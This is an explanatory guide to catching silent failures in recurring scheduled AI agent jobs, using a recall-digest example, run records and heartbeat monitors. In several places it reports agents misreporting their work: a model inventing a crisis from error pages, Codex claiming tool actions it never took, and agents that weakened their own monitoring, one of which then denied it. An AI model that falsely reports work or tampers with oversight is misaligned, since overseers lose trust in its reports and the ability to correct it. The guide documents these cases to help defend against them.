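# Catching silent failures in recurring scheduled AI agent jobs

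## What a silent failure in a scheduled agent job is

A scheduled agent job is a task that an AI system repeats at set times, usually with nobody watching. It might read sources, update records and send a report. A silent failure is a run that doesn't achieve its purpose even though every automatic status shows it as healthy. For example, the report might arrive on time and read well, but part of the work is missing, out of date or invented.

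### Agents, jobs and runs

An agent is a language model (a program that produces text) that works in steps and calls tools. A tool is ordinary software that the model can send a request to, for example to fetch a web page or add a row to a table. The model uses the result the tool returns to choose its next step, and this repeats until the model stops. A job is a task with a fixed instruction, called the prompt, that an agent repeats on a schedule, and each execution of the job is a run. Each run leaves a trace, a step-by-step log of model messages, tool calls and tool results, which some products call a transcript.

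A scheduler is the program that starts the runs. The classic one is cron, which came with early Unix systems, and much newer products still use its notation. In that notation, `0 6 * * 1-5` means minute 0 of hour 6, on any date in any month, Monday to Friday.

AI companies now host their own schedulers. In the November 2026 documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic describes a scheduled task as a saved prompt, plus code repositories and connections to outside services, that runs automatically on a server. In one suggested job, the agent runs every weeknight. It reads the issues opened in a software project since the last run, labels them, assigns each one to someone and posts a summary to Slack for the team to read in the morning.

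Ordinary scripts can do much of this, and they can also fail silently. But a script given the same input normally takes the same path every time, and an agent may not. Given the same prompt, an agent might retry a failed request on Monday and give up on the same request on Tuesday. For this reason, Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends running each test task several times.

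Agents also handle errors differently from scripts. A script that expects a list of notices and receives an error page will often crash because the page has the wrong form, and the scheduler can detect the crash. A language model can continue from almost any text, so it can treat the error page as material to write about. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent turned an error page into a confident analysis of an industry crisis that did not exist, while every software test kept passing.

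An agent's own account of a run is weak evidence of what happened. Anthropic's testing guide gives the example of a flight booking. The agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### What "Succeeded" means

Most people look first at a finished run's status. Claude Code has three statuses, which Anthropic defines narrowly. Succeeded means that the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. Failed means that the session did not finish normally, for instance because it stopped unexpectedly or ended on an error. Cancelled means that the run did not fail and its session is now in the archive, so archiving a successful run changes its status to Cancelled. The list of past runs labels failed and cancelled runs but not successful ones.

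According to the documentation, the three statuses cover "how the session ended, not whether Claude completed the work". Blocked network requests, missing tools and tasks that the agent could not complete appear in the transcript but not on the status row.

A scheduled task in Claude Code can easily fail this way. By default it can reach only a fixed list of internet addresses, mainly those that programmers need, and a direct request to any other address returns a 403 (refused) error. A job that reads public websites directly could get that error on every run until somebody extended the list, and each run could still end as Succeeded.

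Other schedulers leave a similar gap. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs with findings go to the user's inbox and runs with nothing to report go straight to the archive, according to OpenAI's *Automations*. *Automations* also says that tool calls fail when the safety settings forbid what they need, such as network access. A run that found nothing because its tools failed could therefore be archived unread. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks*, which covers ChatGPT, tells users to review every run. That is sound advice for a job's first week, but it is hard to keep up for a weekday job, which runs about 260 times a year.

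GitHub (2026) describes a real run of Architecture Guardian, a scheduled agent that inspects code for structural problems and stays silent when it finds none. The network blocked 3 of the agent's 8 requests, but the run completed successfully with nothing to report. GitHub presents this as an agent coping well with friction, which may be right, since nothing in its account suggests that the blocked requests mattered. Still, a developer who received no message that day could not have known whether the agent had checked everything and found no problems, or had checked only the part it could reach.

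GitHub's system has a partial remedy. *Safe Outputs* lists separate signals for having nothing to do, an incomplete run, a missing tool and missing data. An agent that uses them properly removes much of the ambiguity, but it first has to detect that something is missing.

### The recall digest

An invented job shows what happens when it does not know. A retailer wants to hear about product recalls. Each weekday at 06:00 UTC an agent reads 12 feeds, which are machine-readable lists of notices from safety agencies and manufacturers. It adds one row to a table for every new notice and then posts a short digest for the staff. The last 14 good runs added these numbers of rows:

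41, 38, 44, 40, 39, 43, 42, 37, 45, 40, 41, 39, 42, 43

The average is 41, the lowest 37 and the highest 45. Today the job added 29.

The cause was an error page that one feed's server returned this morning in place of the usual 12 or so notices. The tool that fetches the feeds found no notices in the page and passed an empty list to the agent. The agent therefore received news from eleven feeds and none from the twelfth, which is not unusual. It added the 29 rows and wrote a digest describing a quiet day, and the job ended with the status Succeeded.

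Reading the trace would not help much, because it contains the empty list but not the error page behind it. A signal for missing data would not help either, because the agent had no reason to send one. If tomorrow's run requests only notices published since today's run, the twelve missing notices will never reach the table, and some of those products may still be on the shelves.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, define a silent failure in nearly the same way, as a run where the agent misses the goal without an error or a crash. They separate omissions, where the agent stops early and someone could still finish the job, from harmful actions, which make the goal impossible to reach. Among 596 failed runs in simulated airline and retail customer service, they could confirm a harmful action in only 66. The agent was fairly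 weak, succeeding in only 64 of 660 runs, so the proportions may not hold for current models. The recall run is an omission by their definition, as long as someone can still fetch the twelve notices.

A false success is a narrower case, in which the agent claims to have finished the work but the state of the system contradicts the claim. The digest would have been a false success if the agent had reported 41 new rows in it while the table held 29.

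### Why a high success rate is not enough

One good result doesn't show that a job is reliable enough to schedule, because a scheduled job has to work every time. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, it will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

Current models score far above 75% on easy tasks, but they still do worse when every one of several tries must be right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. To measure consistency, the researchers grouped the questions into families of four, each with one question and three close variants. A family counts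 only if a model answers all four versions correctly on all four tries, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%.

These percentages can't serve as estimates for a job like the recall digest, because the questions involved no tools, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and the researchers built each family around a question that at least one model had already got wrong. The direction of the gap does carry over, and perhaps something about its size. If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right about 61% of the time. The actual figure was 86%, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. A recurring job with the same pattern would run correctly for long stretches, then fail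 repeatedly once its inputs contained something the model handles badly.

Bunching does not change the long-run average. A job that works 99% of the time and runs on 260 weekdays a year will produce two or three bad runs in a typical year, and if they are silent, the owner will not know which runs they were.

### Four things to check a run against

Neither the status nor the agent's report is enough to tell whether the run succeeded, so a check has to compare the run with something else. There are four possible comparisons, and the recall run passes two of them.

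| Compare the run with | What to ask | Today's recall run |
|---|---|---|
| Its schedule | Did it start on time, finish, and happen only once? | Passes: it started at 06:00 UTC and ended normally |
| Its sources | Did every source deliver, and does the output match what the sources hold? | Fails: 1 feed of 12 delivered an error page |
| The state it claims to have changed | Do the claimed changes exist? | Passes: the agent reported 29 rows and the table has 29 new rows |
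| Earlier runs | Does it resemble runs known to be good? | Fails: 29 rows, against 37 to 45 before |

If the agent instead read all 12 feeds, reported 41 new rows and wrote none, the run would fail a check of the table's state. Compared with earlier runs, it would look normal if the check took its row count from the digest, but abnormal if the check counted the rows in the table.

The comparison with earlier runs depends on knowing that those runs were good. Naagarajan and Streif use a set of "trusted runs", successful runs that an operator can recognise from their results, as the baseline for a new run. Here, the baseline is the 14 recall runs. Even a sound baseline can show only that a run is unusual. A quiet morning could also produce 29 rows, so telling it apart from a failure requires checking the feeds.

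### How to measure a check

Any check will miss some failures and flag some good runs. Four numbers describe how well a check performs, and you can get the first three just by counting. Suppose the recall job has run 200 times and failed 10 times, and a check flagged 8 of the 10 failed runs and 19 of the 190 good ones, for a total of 27.

- Recall is the share of failed runs that the check flags: 8 of 10, or 80%. (The word has nothing to do with product recalls.)
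- The false alarm rate is the share of good runs that it flags: 19 of 190, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged runs that really failed: 8 of 27, or about 30%.

Precision depends heavily on how often the job fails. If only 10 runs in 1,000 fail, the same check, with the same recall and false alarm rate, still catches 8 of them but also flags 99 good runs, so precision drops to about 7%. A reviewer would have to open roughly thirteen flagged runs to find each real failure. Naagarajan and Streif, whose detector allows a 10% false alarm rate in its main results, run into this problem and conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review rather than replace the reviewer.

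The fourth number, AUROC, measures how well a score puts runs in order. It is the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a run's score could be the number of rows by which it falls short of 41. Three good runs with 41, 39 and 37 rows then score 0, 2 and 4. Today's failed run scores 12, and another failed run, in which the agent added 40 rows but copied several dates wrongly, scores 1. Today's run scores higher than all three good runs, but the run with the wrong dates scores higher than only the first. The score therefore ranks 4 of the 6 pairs of failed and good runs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

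A score can also fall below 0.5, which means it tends to rank good runs as more likely failures than the runs that failed. Naagarajan and Streif tested trace length as a sign of failure. It scored 0.740 on the airline tasks, because failing agents worked longer before they gave up, but 0.456 on the retail tasks, where failing runs were slightly shorter than good ones.

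## How scheduled agent jobs have failed unnoticed

One of the most detailed records of silent failures in scheduled agent jobs comes from a single personal assistant, which Wei Wu, an independent researcher, built and operates. Wu analyzes how it failed in *When Errors Become Narratives*, the June 2026 study that reported the invented industry crisis.

The assistant has run continuously since March 2026. It has about 40 scheduled jobs, including ones that collect material from the web, look for themes in saved notes and send digests to the user. Wu tested it with 4,286 unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of code) and 827 further checks on the code and its configuration. Over eight weeks Wu still documented 22 incidents, and the tests and checks kept passing during most of them.

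### How Wu chose and sorted the incidents

To be included in the study, a failure had to go on for some time while the system's indicators looked healthy, and Wu had to trace it to its cause. Wu also included a few cases where an alert arrived but contained nothing a person could act on. Wu estimates that someone else might disagree about whether to include two or three of the incidents.

Wu sorted the incidents into five classes by mechanism:

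- Environment quirks: a program works where the developer wrote it, but not on the machine where it has to run.
- Wrong design assumptions: one piece of code expects something that another piece does not supply.
- Swallowed or diluted errors: an error occurs, but the software drops it or strips out the cause before anyone sees it.
- Fabrication from polluted context: a model receives material that does not belong in its input and writes a plausible story around it.
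- Omitted operational steps: the code is right, but nobody did something that it needed in order to run, or the tools for diagnosing the problem were themselves failing.

The last class is the largest, with 8 incidents, including a job that was built but never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. Fabrication accounts for 4 incidents, and the other three classes account for the remaining 10.

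A typical wrong assumption was that the model would always write exactly three lines for each item. The model sometimes left one out, so the parser, the code that splits text into fields, moved every later field up by one, and users received messages with a separator in place of the title. Tests often miss this kind of mistake because the same person writes the test and the code. In another incident, 12 tests passed on sample text with headings in a format that the real program never produces.

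In one case of a swallowed error, an automated tool added a line to eight job scripts but left out a second line that the first one needed. The new line crashed in all eight. A safety mechanism designed to keep jobs running caught the crashes, so the jobs ran without the validation that Wu had meant to add, and every test passed.

### From a malformed character to an invented crisis

The invented crisis started in a nightly job that looks for common themes in about 290 notes. A series of model calls extracts signals from the notes, and a final call combines the signals into a digest. One night the following happened:

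1. Some text from the web contained a malformed character, half of a two-part character code.
2. The program that packed the text into a request crashed on the character partway through and left the request incomplete.
3. The next program refused the incomplete request and returned HTTP 400, the standard code for a bad request.
4. The extraction step printed this error on the wrong channel. Programs usually have one output channel for results and another for diagnostics, and the error went out with the results.
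5. The job saved everything on the results channel as extracted signals, so its store filled up with lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
6. The final model call received those lines, along with an instruction to find themes across different fields. The model wrote a confident analysis of a platform crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
7. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

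Wu concludes that every component behaved as designed. The problem was in how the components fitted together, which unit tests can miss because they mostly check components one at a time. Wu then added several defences, including a step that cleans up malformed characters. The most important was three characters of code that send the diagnostics to their own channel.

Accurate context can also mislead a model. In another incident, an evening digest job gave its model a list of research papers relevant to the user's project. The papers were real, but nothing in the context explained why they were included. The model inferred that the project had released something, announced a version number that exists only in an internal change log, and made up a source for the news.

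These incidents don't show how often a model will pass on a hidden error. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SilentProbe* with twelve models and live commercial data services. They chose services that accept only certain search terms but don't publish the full list. One service returned 28,417 people for `vp` and none for `vice_president`, with a success code both times.

When a search failed silently like this, the models noticed in 12% of cases and never repaired the failure. In 41% of cases they told the user there was nothing to find, and in 12% they invented a figure. These percentages cover only searches that failed, so they don't measure how often searches fail this way. Several of the researchers work for Monid, the company whose gateway they used to reach the services.

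The same service also ignored a company-size filter that was in the wrong format and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no filter. An agent would have had little reason to doubt this list, whereas an empty answer can at least look suspicious.

The empty list in the recall digest misled its agent in the same way as the search for vice presidents. A more capable model might be more suspicious of such answers, but Li and colleagues made much more progress by changing the service's description to list the accepted terms in a form that software can enforce. The models missed the right term on all 88 attempts before the change and on none of the 89 after it.

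### The diluted error and the fabricated success

Ordinary software also hid errors in Wu's system. An evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which means only that one server got an unusable answer from another. The system had switched to a backup model provider after its main one failed repeatedly, but the daytime jobs had already used up the backup's free quota.

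The backup provider's reply contained this explanation, but it didn't reach the alert. An adapter wrapped the reply in a 502 error, a proxy passed the error on without reading the text inside, and the last program kept only the error code and its standard name. This is one of the borderline incidents because an alert did go out, and someone reading it could tell that the digest had failed but not what to fix.

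The fabricated success happened in a weekly review job. When the call to the model failed, a fallback script picked out leftover headings and delivered them as the review. The job then recorded in its status file that a model had written the text, because the code always wrote that value. The review looked plausible enough to pass a casual reading for weeks. A check that looks only for model mistakes would have missed the fabrication, because no model took part in it.

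*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), an October follow-up on the same assistant, reports a longer-lasting failure. Two jobs that save material to a knowledge base called the note-writing program using options it did not support. The program discarded the material, wrote a note containing only the name of the first option, printed "recorded" and returned success. This happened 327 times in about five months, and the weekly review and nightly digest used the junk notes as input. Wu found them during an unrelated check, when a count that should have been positive was zero.

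### How long the failures lasted and who found them

The failures in the June study went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The shortest began when the agent wrote notes into a file that also controlled its replies. The longest was a backup that the operating system kept blocking. The next test or run usually exposed plain coding mistakes. The failures that lasted for weeks were in areas that no test covered, such as system permissions, code deployment and the monitoring itself. In Wu's experience, noticing a silent failure took roughly 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

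The 60-day maximum probably understates how long failures can go unnoticed. The assistant had been running only since March, so no failure could have lasted much longer than three months when the study came out. The study also missed the junk notes, which Wu found on 28 September. The jobs had been writing them for five months, since the end of April, so that failure had already begun when Wu published the study.

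A person found about 70% of the failures by looking at the output as a user would. Typical clues were a digest that seemed shallow or an analysis from the day before that had not arrived. Unit tests found almost none, partly because a failure that a test catches straight away doesn't count as silent. During the study, Wu began spending 30 minutes a week looking at the output without touching any code, and kept finding more this way than the automatic checks did.

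Having a second model read every digest would have missed most of the failures Wu reviewed. For the follow-up, Wu checked whether a program that reads the delivered text could have detected each of 24 incidents. It could have detected 3 fully and 5 in part. The other 16 left no text for it to read, for instance because a process had died or the operating system had refused access. Such a program can't detect a missing digest, but a person who expects one every morning may notice, which helps explain how people found so many of these failures.

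### Why fixing the trigger is not enough

In Wu's analysis, nearly every incident had a trigger that started it, an amplifier that spread it and a concealer that hid it. In the recall digest, the trigger is the error page from one feed's server, the amplifier is the tool that turns that page into an empty list, and the concealer is the status "Succeeded".

The retailer could fix the trigger by repairing that server, but next month another feed might time out or change its format, and the tool would return another empty list. Making the tool report an error whenever it could not read a feed would cover all of these cases. Wu argues more generally that nobody can list every possible trigger, but the amplifiers and concealers are part of the system, where its owner can find and change them.

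The repeat failures in the June study support this, since every one followed a repair that had dealt only with the trigger. The eight broken job scripts are an example, because Wu had fixed the same kind of missing line in a different script two days earlier. Mistakes stopped coming back once Wu had written a program to search all the code for them. However, the study lasted only eight weeks, and Wu's audit found that such checks are much better at stopping old failures than new ones.

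Several faults can hide the same failure. When the program that connects the assistant to its messaging channels went down for nine hours, three alarms failed to reach anyone. A filter for quiet hours blocked the alert, even on the emergency channel. Another monitor logged a warning but did not send it, and a restart script reported success without checking that anything had restarted.

Repairs can also move a failure somewhere else. In August, Wu noticed that the nightly digest was taking nearly all its citations from a single month, because the job always read the same end of a growing archive. The first repair only made the job favour the other end. Its 22 tests all passed, but none of them checked the mix of months the user would see.

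### Whether other systems fail the same way

Wu's counts come from one system with one operator over eight weeks, and Wu does not offer them as estimates for other systems. An operator who reads every digest closely will find more failures that way, so the 70% could be lower elsewhere. Wu labelled the incidents without an independent second labeller. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build the system, write up the incidents and draft the paper. Wu discloses this and has published the incident reports so other people can check the counts, but the study doesn't include failures that nobody has found yet.

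The mechanisms are better supported than the counts, because other developers have run into similar ones. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes ten failures that the developers of a memory system for agents found while running it on two machines for a month. In each, some output did not mean what its label indicated. Eight were in the system. The other two, an overhead figure and the benchmark command that produced it, came from the developers' earlier paper about the system. The system passed all eleven of its fault tests while all ten failures were present.

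In *Taxi*, Dar (2026) describes five problems in deployed agents that nobody would have noticed from the outcomes of the runs. In one, a search tool wrongly returned no matches for valid search patterns. The agents usually tried something else and often finished the task, so no single run looked broken. In another, a revoked access key caused failures across many unrelated runs. Users found both problems by grouping similar steps from many runs. Dar works for Rival, which developed the grouping tool, and gives no rates.

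Scheduling can also be unreliable. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an experiment with agents on OpenClaw, the open-source framework underlying Wu's assistant, scheduled tasks often failed to start. *Loop Engineering* (2026), an account of coding agents in production, describes retried tasks that repeat work already done, such as opening the same code change or deploying the same software twice.

In the largest independent study, *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues started from 32,373 bug reports about four popular agent products and frameworks. They kept 255 in which the failure depended on both what the model wrote and how the surrounding software handled it. Silent errors were the largest group, with 108 reports, compared with 71 for crashes.

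Failures were especially likely to be silent when the model ignored an instruction (54 of 67 reports) or made a false statement about what it had done or seen (18 of 20). In one report, Codex claimed to have started a web application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. It had no access to those tools, and the log contained no such calls.

These proportions can't be carried over directly to scheduled jobs. People usually watch a coding agent while it works, and somebody had to notice each failure to report it. Silent errors therefore probably make up a larger share of failures than in the 108 reports, at least where nobody is watching.

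*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a better-known classification of agent failures. It identifies 14 kinds of failure from 150 traces of agents working together, and groups them into system design, coordination between agents and checking of results. Its labels are more reliable than Wu's because several experts labelled the same traces and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the classification can include only failures that appear in a trace. A job that never starts has no trace, and a trace may end before another program is due to deliver the digest. Wu's classes therefore cover more of what can go wrong with a scheduled job.

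### Which check could see which failure

Most of these failures would have shown up in a comparison with the schedule, the sources, the state of the system or earlier runs, but a few can only be found in the trace. The matches below between failures and checks are based on how each failure worked, so they don't show how reliably a check would catch it in practice.

| What went wrong | Example | Compare the run with | What would give it away |
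|---|---|---|---|
| The job never started | The finished job that nobody had scheduled | Its schedule | No run at the expected time |
| A retry repeated the work | The same code change, opened twice | Its schedule and the state of the system | Two runs for one time slot, or two identical changes |
| The software stripped out the cause of an error | The 502 message | Its schedule, then the provider's original reply | The digest is missing, and the reply explains why |
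| The operating system blocked the work | The 60-day backup failure | The state of the system | No new backup exists |
| A program reported success but saved nothing useful | The 327 junk notes | The state of the system | The saved notes do not contain the material |
| An error message became input | The Hugging Face crisis | Its sources | No source mentions a crisis |
| A service misread the query | No results for `vice_president` | Its sources | A search with a known answer also comes back empty |
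| Code misread the model's output | Separators in place of titles | Its sources | The titles do not match the original items |
| The job used only part of its material | Citations from a single month | Earlier runs known to be good | The mix of months is much narrower than usual |
| The job skipped a step | Eight scripts without their validation | Its trace | Nothing shows that the validation ran |
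| The agent described work it had not done | The browser test in Codex | Its trace | No tool call matches the claim |

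## Recording each run so that it can be checked

The recall run looked healthy partly because the tool that reads the feeds threw away the error page and kept no facts about it.

A run record is a short structured summary of such facts, with the same fields for every run, so a program can compare runs without reading their full traces.

### The fields of a run record

Several programs contribute to the record, including the wrapper, the ordinary program that starts the agent, passes on its tool calls and collects the results. The table shows a record for the recall run, dated Friday 4 December 2026.

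| Field | Today's run | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Job and scheduled start | recall-digest, 06:00:00 UTC | Scheduler |
| Actual start and end | 06:00:04 and 06:05:37 | Wrapper |
| Prompt | Hash `7c1e90b2` | Wrapper |
| Model | Requested `model-a`, answered by `model-a-2026-11` | Wrapper, from the provider's reply |
| Tools | Feed reader 3.2, table writer 1.8, message sender 2.0 | Wrapper |
| Sources | 12 requested, 12 responded, 11 with notices | Feed reader |
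| Tool calls | 42 calls, 0 errors | Wrapper |
| Rows written | 29, with identifiers 88412 to 88440 | Table writer, from the database's reply |
| Digest sent | Message 5531, 164 words | Message sender, from the messaging service's reply |
| Tokens and cost | 61,300 in, 4,900 out, $0.26 | Wrapper, from the provider's reply |
| Declared outcome | Done | Agent |
| Summary | A quiet day with 29 new recalls | Agent |

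(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token.)

The line for sources is only a total. Behind it, the feed reader stores one entry per feed. Here are three of the twelve:

| Source | Fetched at | Response status | Size | Notices | Newest notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed 6 | 06:00:11 | 200 | 18 KB | 5 | 3 December, 16:20 |
| Feed 7 | 06:00:13 | 200 | 2 KB | 0 | None |
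| Feed 8 | 06:00:14 | 200 | 11 KB | 3 | 3 December, 19:05 |

Feed 7 is the broken one. Its small size, zero notices and missing date make it stand out. Its status is 200, the standard code for success, but a server can send an error page with that code. The date is also useful when a server returns last week's copy of a feed, which could have a normal status, size and number of notices.

The record of each run needs a hash of the prompt, a short code that changes when anyone edits the prompt. Without one, an owner can easily miss a change to the instructions. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system that runs Architecture Guardian, each workflow has a file of written instructions and a second file that GitHub's software generates from it. The second file contains permissions and fixed versions of the components. People can edit the instructions without regenerating the second file, and the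 edit takes effect on the next run. An owner who tracked only the generated file would see no change.

The record needs both the model name the job requested and the name of the version that ran, because a provider may use a particular dated version when a job requests a general name. If the provider changes that version, the job's behaviour may change even though nobody edited the job.

Identifiers are more useful than counts alone because a separate program can use them to look up each row. They have to come from the system that stored the data. When an agent in GitHub's system requests a change, it immediately receives an identifier for the request, but GitHub warns that this identifier confirms only that the system recorded the request. The new issue or comment gets its own identifier later, if the change succeeds.

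The record of an error should include the original message as well as the code. After the two days of unexplained 502 errors, Wu required every program that passes on an error to pass on its cause too.

### Evidence and claims

The agent writes only the last two fields in the recall record, so these are claims, while the other fields are evidence because other programs measured them. If the agent reports 41 new rows but the database returned 29 identifiers, the record should keep both numbers, because the mismatch is the best sign of a false success.

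Code can record false evidence too. The weekly review in Wu's system always recorded that a model had written the text, whether or not one had. While Wu was investigating the backup that failed for 60 days, the operating system also blocked some of the diagnostic programs. They returned nothing, and the diagnosis recorded that as normal. Wu then changed the programs to capture error messages separately and to label refusals as such.

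Every measured field therefore needs a way to show that the measurement failed. For feed 7, the recall job's feed reader should have written "unreadable" instead of 0, because it would also write 0 for a feed with no news.

### Ending every run with a declared outcome

A run that changes nothing may have had nothing to do, or it may have been unable to do its work. If the agent reports the outcome in free text, a program has to interpret the wording each time to tell which happened. It is easier to have the agent choose from a fixed list of outcomes.

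GitHub Agentic Workflows has such a list. By default the agent can only read. To change something, it submits a structured request, and a separate job with write permission carries it out. The agent can also use this route to submit four kinds of report without requesting a change to the project. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, requires even partial implementations to support all four.

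| Report | What the agent records | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | Why no action was needed | The message appears in the run's summary |
| Missing tool | A tool that is unavailable or lacks permission | The run gets a failure category, and the report does not count as completing the task |
| Missing data | What data it needs and why, with possible alternatives | As for a missing tool; the owner can also have each report open an issue |
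| Incomplete | That it could not finish, and the reason | A failure report, normally even if the run also produced ordinary output |

By default, failures open an issue, an entry in the project's list of things to deal with.

GitHub runs a program after the agent finishes. If the agent has sent none of these reports and asked for no change, the program reports the run as incomplete, not as a no-op, and includes any cause it can establish, such as a crash, failed tool calls or an exhausted token budget. This covers agents that forget to report, although GitHub also tells authors to explicitly instruct the agent in the prompt to send a no-op when there is nothing to do. Agents often try the no-op tool out first, so the system ignores messages such as "test" and accepts two no-ops per run.

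The reports are still the agent's claims. GitHub categorizes a successful no-op run as "reported no action", which, according to its documentation, doesn't verify that the task is complete. If the agent gives a reason for an incomplete run, the failure report labels that reason unverified. A reader could have concluded little from a no-op report on the Architecture Guardian run, for example, without seeing the number of blocked requests beside it.

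The agent also has to notice that data is missing before it can report it. The recall agent did not notice a gap, so it would have reported its run as complete.

For this reason the wrapper should work out an outcome of its own from the measured fields and store it next to the agent's. A recall job could use five values:

- Done: every source was readable, and the job wrote what it found.
- Nothing to do: every source was readable, and none had anything new.
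- Partly done: at least one source or one write failed.
- Could not do it: the job had no usable input or could not write.
- No outcome: the agent stopped without declaring one.

With feed 7 marked unreadable, the wrapper would record "partly done" where the agent reported "done". That mismatch is worth an alert, and detecting it doesn't require a second model or a history of earlier runs.

The wrapper must treat any value outside the list as a failure. Wu's audit program counted only the checks with the status "fail". Checks that crashed had the status "error", so the program left them out and reported that every rule held.

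Owners can also lose the benefit of these reports by filtering them. For scheduled workflows with frequent temporary faults, GitHub suggests excluding some categories from the issues it opens, and its example excludes incomplete reports. This reduces noise, but agents also use incomplete reports to signal that their tools have stopped working. If nobody watches the job, the owner should at least count the reports that no longer open an issue.

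### What OpenTelemetry standardises

The wrapper can get some of its data through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for data about what programs do. In its conventions for generative AI, a trace is a tree of spans, and each span is one timed operation. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a guide from May 2026, shows a typical tree, with one span for the agent's whole run and spans beneath it for each model call and tool call. By then, Codex, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot in VS Code could all export data through OpenTelemetry, though Claude Code's traces were still in beta.

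OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the span for an agent's run to name the operation and the model provider, and to give the type of error if the operation ends in one. The span also includes the agent's name and version and the requested model when they are available. The document recommends, but does not require, recording the model that answered, the token counts and the reason the model stopped writing.

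That covers the model, part of the tool history, the timing and the tokens in the recall record. The conventions describe operations, though, and a job owner needs facts about the job, which the owner has to add:

- the time at which the run should have started
- the hash of the prompt
- the size, item count and newest date for each source
- the identifiers and number of things written
- the declared and measured outcomes
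- whether the owner has confirmed the run as good, so that it can join the baseline

An error field can't replace the source entries. Reading feed 7 was a successful tool call, so its span would contain no error.

The field names could still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June, still labelled them "Development", and had not officially released them by 21 August. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI traffic, but advises owners to stay on one version and test it. For recurring jobs, a change could also distort comparisons between runs. If an update renames the field for output tokens, a program looking for the old name may read zero from then on, falsely suggesting that output has collapsed. Storing the version of the conventions in each record makes this error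 easy to diagnose.

Traces are also limited to what programs report. As Wang points out, a gateway (a server that relays calls to models) can record the calls that pass through it but not the tools that an agent runs locally. The conventions include a standard way to attach a check's result to a trace, but the check itself has to be run separately.

### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own record can accidentally damage it. The 13-hour failure in Wu's system began when the agent, after handling an alert, wrote "task complete" notes in a workspace file that the software running the agent reserved for control. Whenever the file contained text, the software instructed the model to reply with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention. The messaging gateway then removed the code word from outgoing messages, as designed.

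For the next 13 hours, the model answered every message from the user with the code word, and the gateway deleted every answer. Wu responded by stopping the agent's general file tools from writing to any file that has a special meaning for the software. A proxy now intercepts these attempts and writes a harmless placeholder instead.

Agents have also interfered with monitoring more directly. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their behaviour, and one of the agents then falsely denied it.

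The wrapper should therefore write the record to a place that the agent has no permission to change, using a password or key that the agent never receives. Asking the agent in its prompt to leave the records alone is too weak. The schedule, the alert settings and the list of trusted runs need the same protection. The agent needs only one tool for adding to the record, which stores its declared outcome and summary in those two fields.

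GitHub separates the two sides in a similar way. It stores the agent's requests as files, which a separate job reads and carries out. The specification forbids passing requests through a shared file system or a network connection, on the grounds that stored files provide access control, a log and evidence of tampering. This protection depends on the owner keeping the defaults, because GitHub also lets authors give the agent direct write permission, and changes made that way bypass the safeguards.

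### Private data and how long to keep it

The short record contains little private data, but a full trace may contain everything the agent read. According to OpenTelemetry, exported data leaves out prompts and tool arguments by default because they can be sensitive, and includes only details such as model names, durations and token counts. GitHub keeps raw logs out of its failure reports because they may contain secrets, and links to the run instead.

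If a run's record leaves out all content, nobody can compare the digest with what the feeds contained or replay the run with the same inputs. The recall job's notices are public, so its owner can store every response. A job that reads customers' emails needs more care. OpenTelemetry's conventions don't specify what to remove, who may see the rest or when to delete it, so Wang advises owners to write those rules before they turn on content recording.

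The time limit for keeping records should reflect how long failures go unnoticed. The longest failure in Wu's June study lasted 60 days, so an owner who deleted everything after 30 days would have lost the records of how it started. A year of recall records is about 260 short entries, so the owner can keep them indefinitely. Full traces and source responses can have a shorter limit, as long as the owner exempts flagged runs and a few trusted ones from deletion.

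## Noticing runs that are missing, late, stuck or duplicated

A run leaves a record only if it gets far enough to write one. If the scheduler never starts the recall job, the job leaves no trace or error, so a program that searches the logs for problems will find none.

In *I Cron-Scheduled 7 AI Agents. 2 Silently Failed for 18 Days*, the developer Imoto describes a similar failure. Imoto had renamed a helper program that two agents' scripts needed. Cron started both scripts every morning, but they crashed before running the agents or reaching the code that would have sent an alert. The cron entries also discarded all error messages. Imoto's dashboard counted runs from their traces, and for 18 days it showed a flat line that was two runs too low. Because the line was steady, it would look healthy to anyone who didn't remember the right number.

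### How a heartbeat works

A heartbeat monitor is a separate service that waits for a sign of success from a job and raises an alert if none arrives in time. Healthchecks, one such service, gives each job its own web address, and the job sends a request (a "ping") to that address when it finishes. The alert doesn't depend on the job's machine, so it still goes out if the machine has lost power or cron has stopped.

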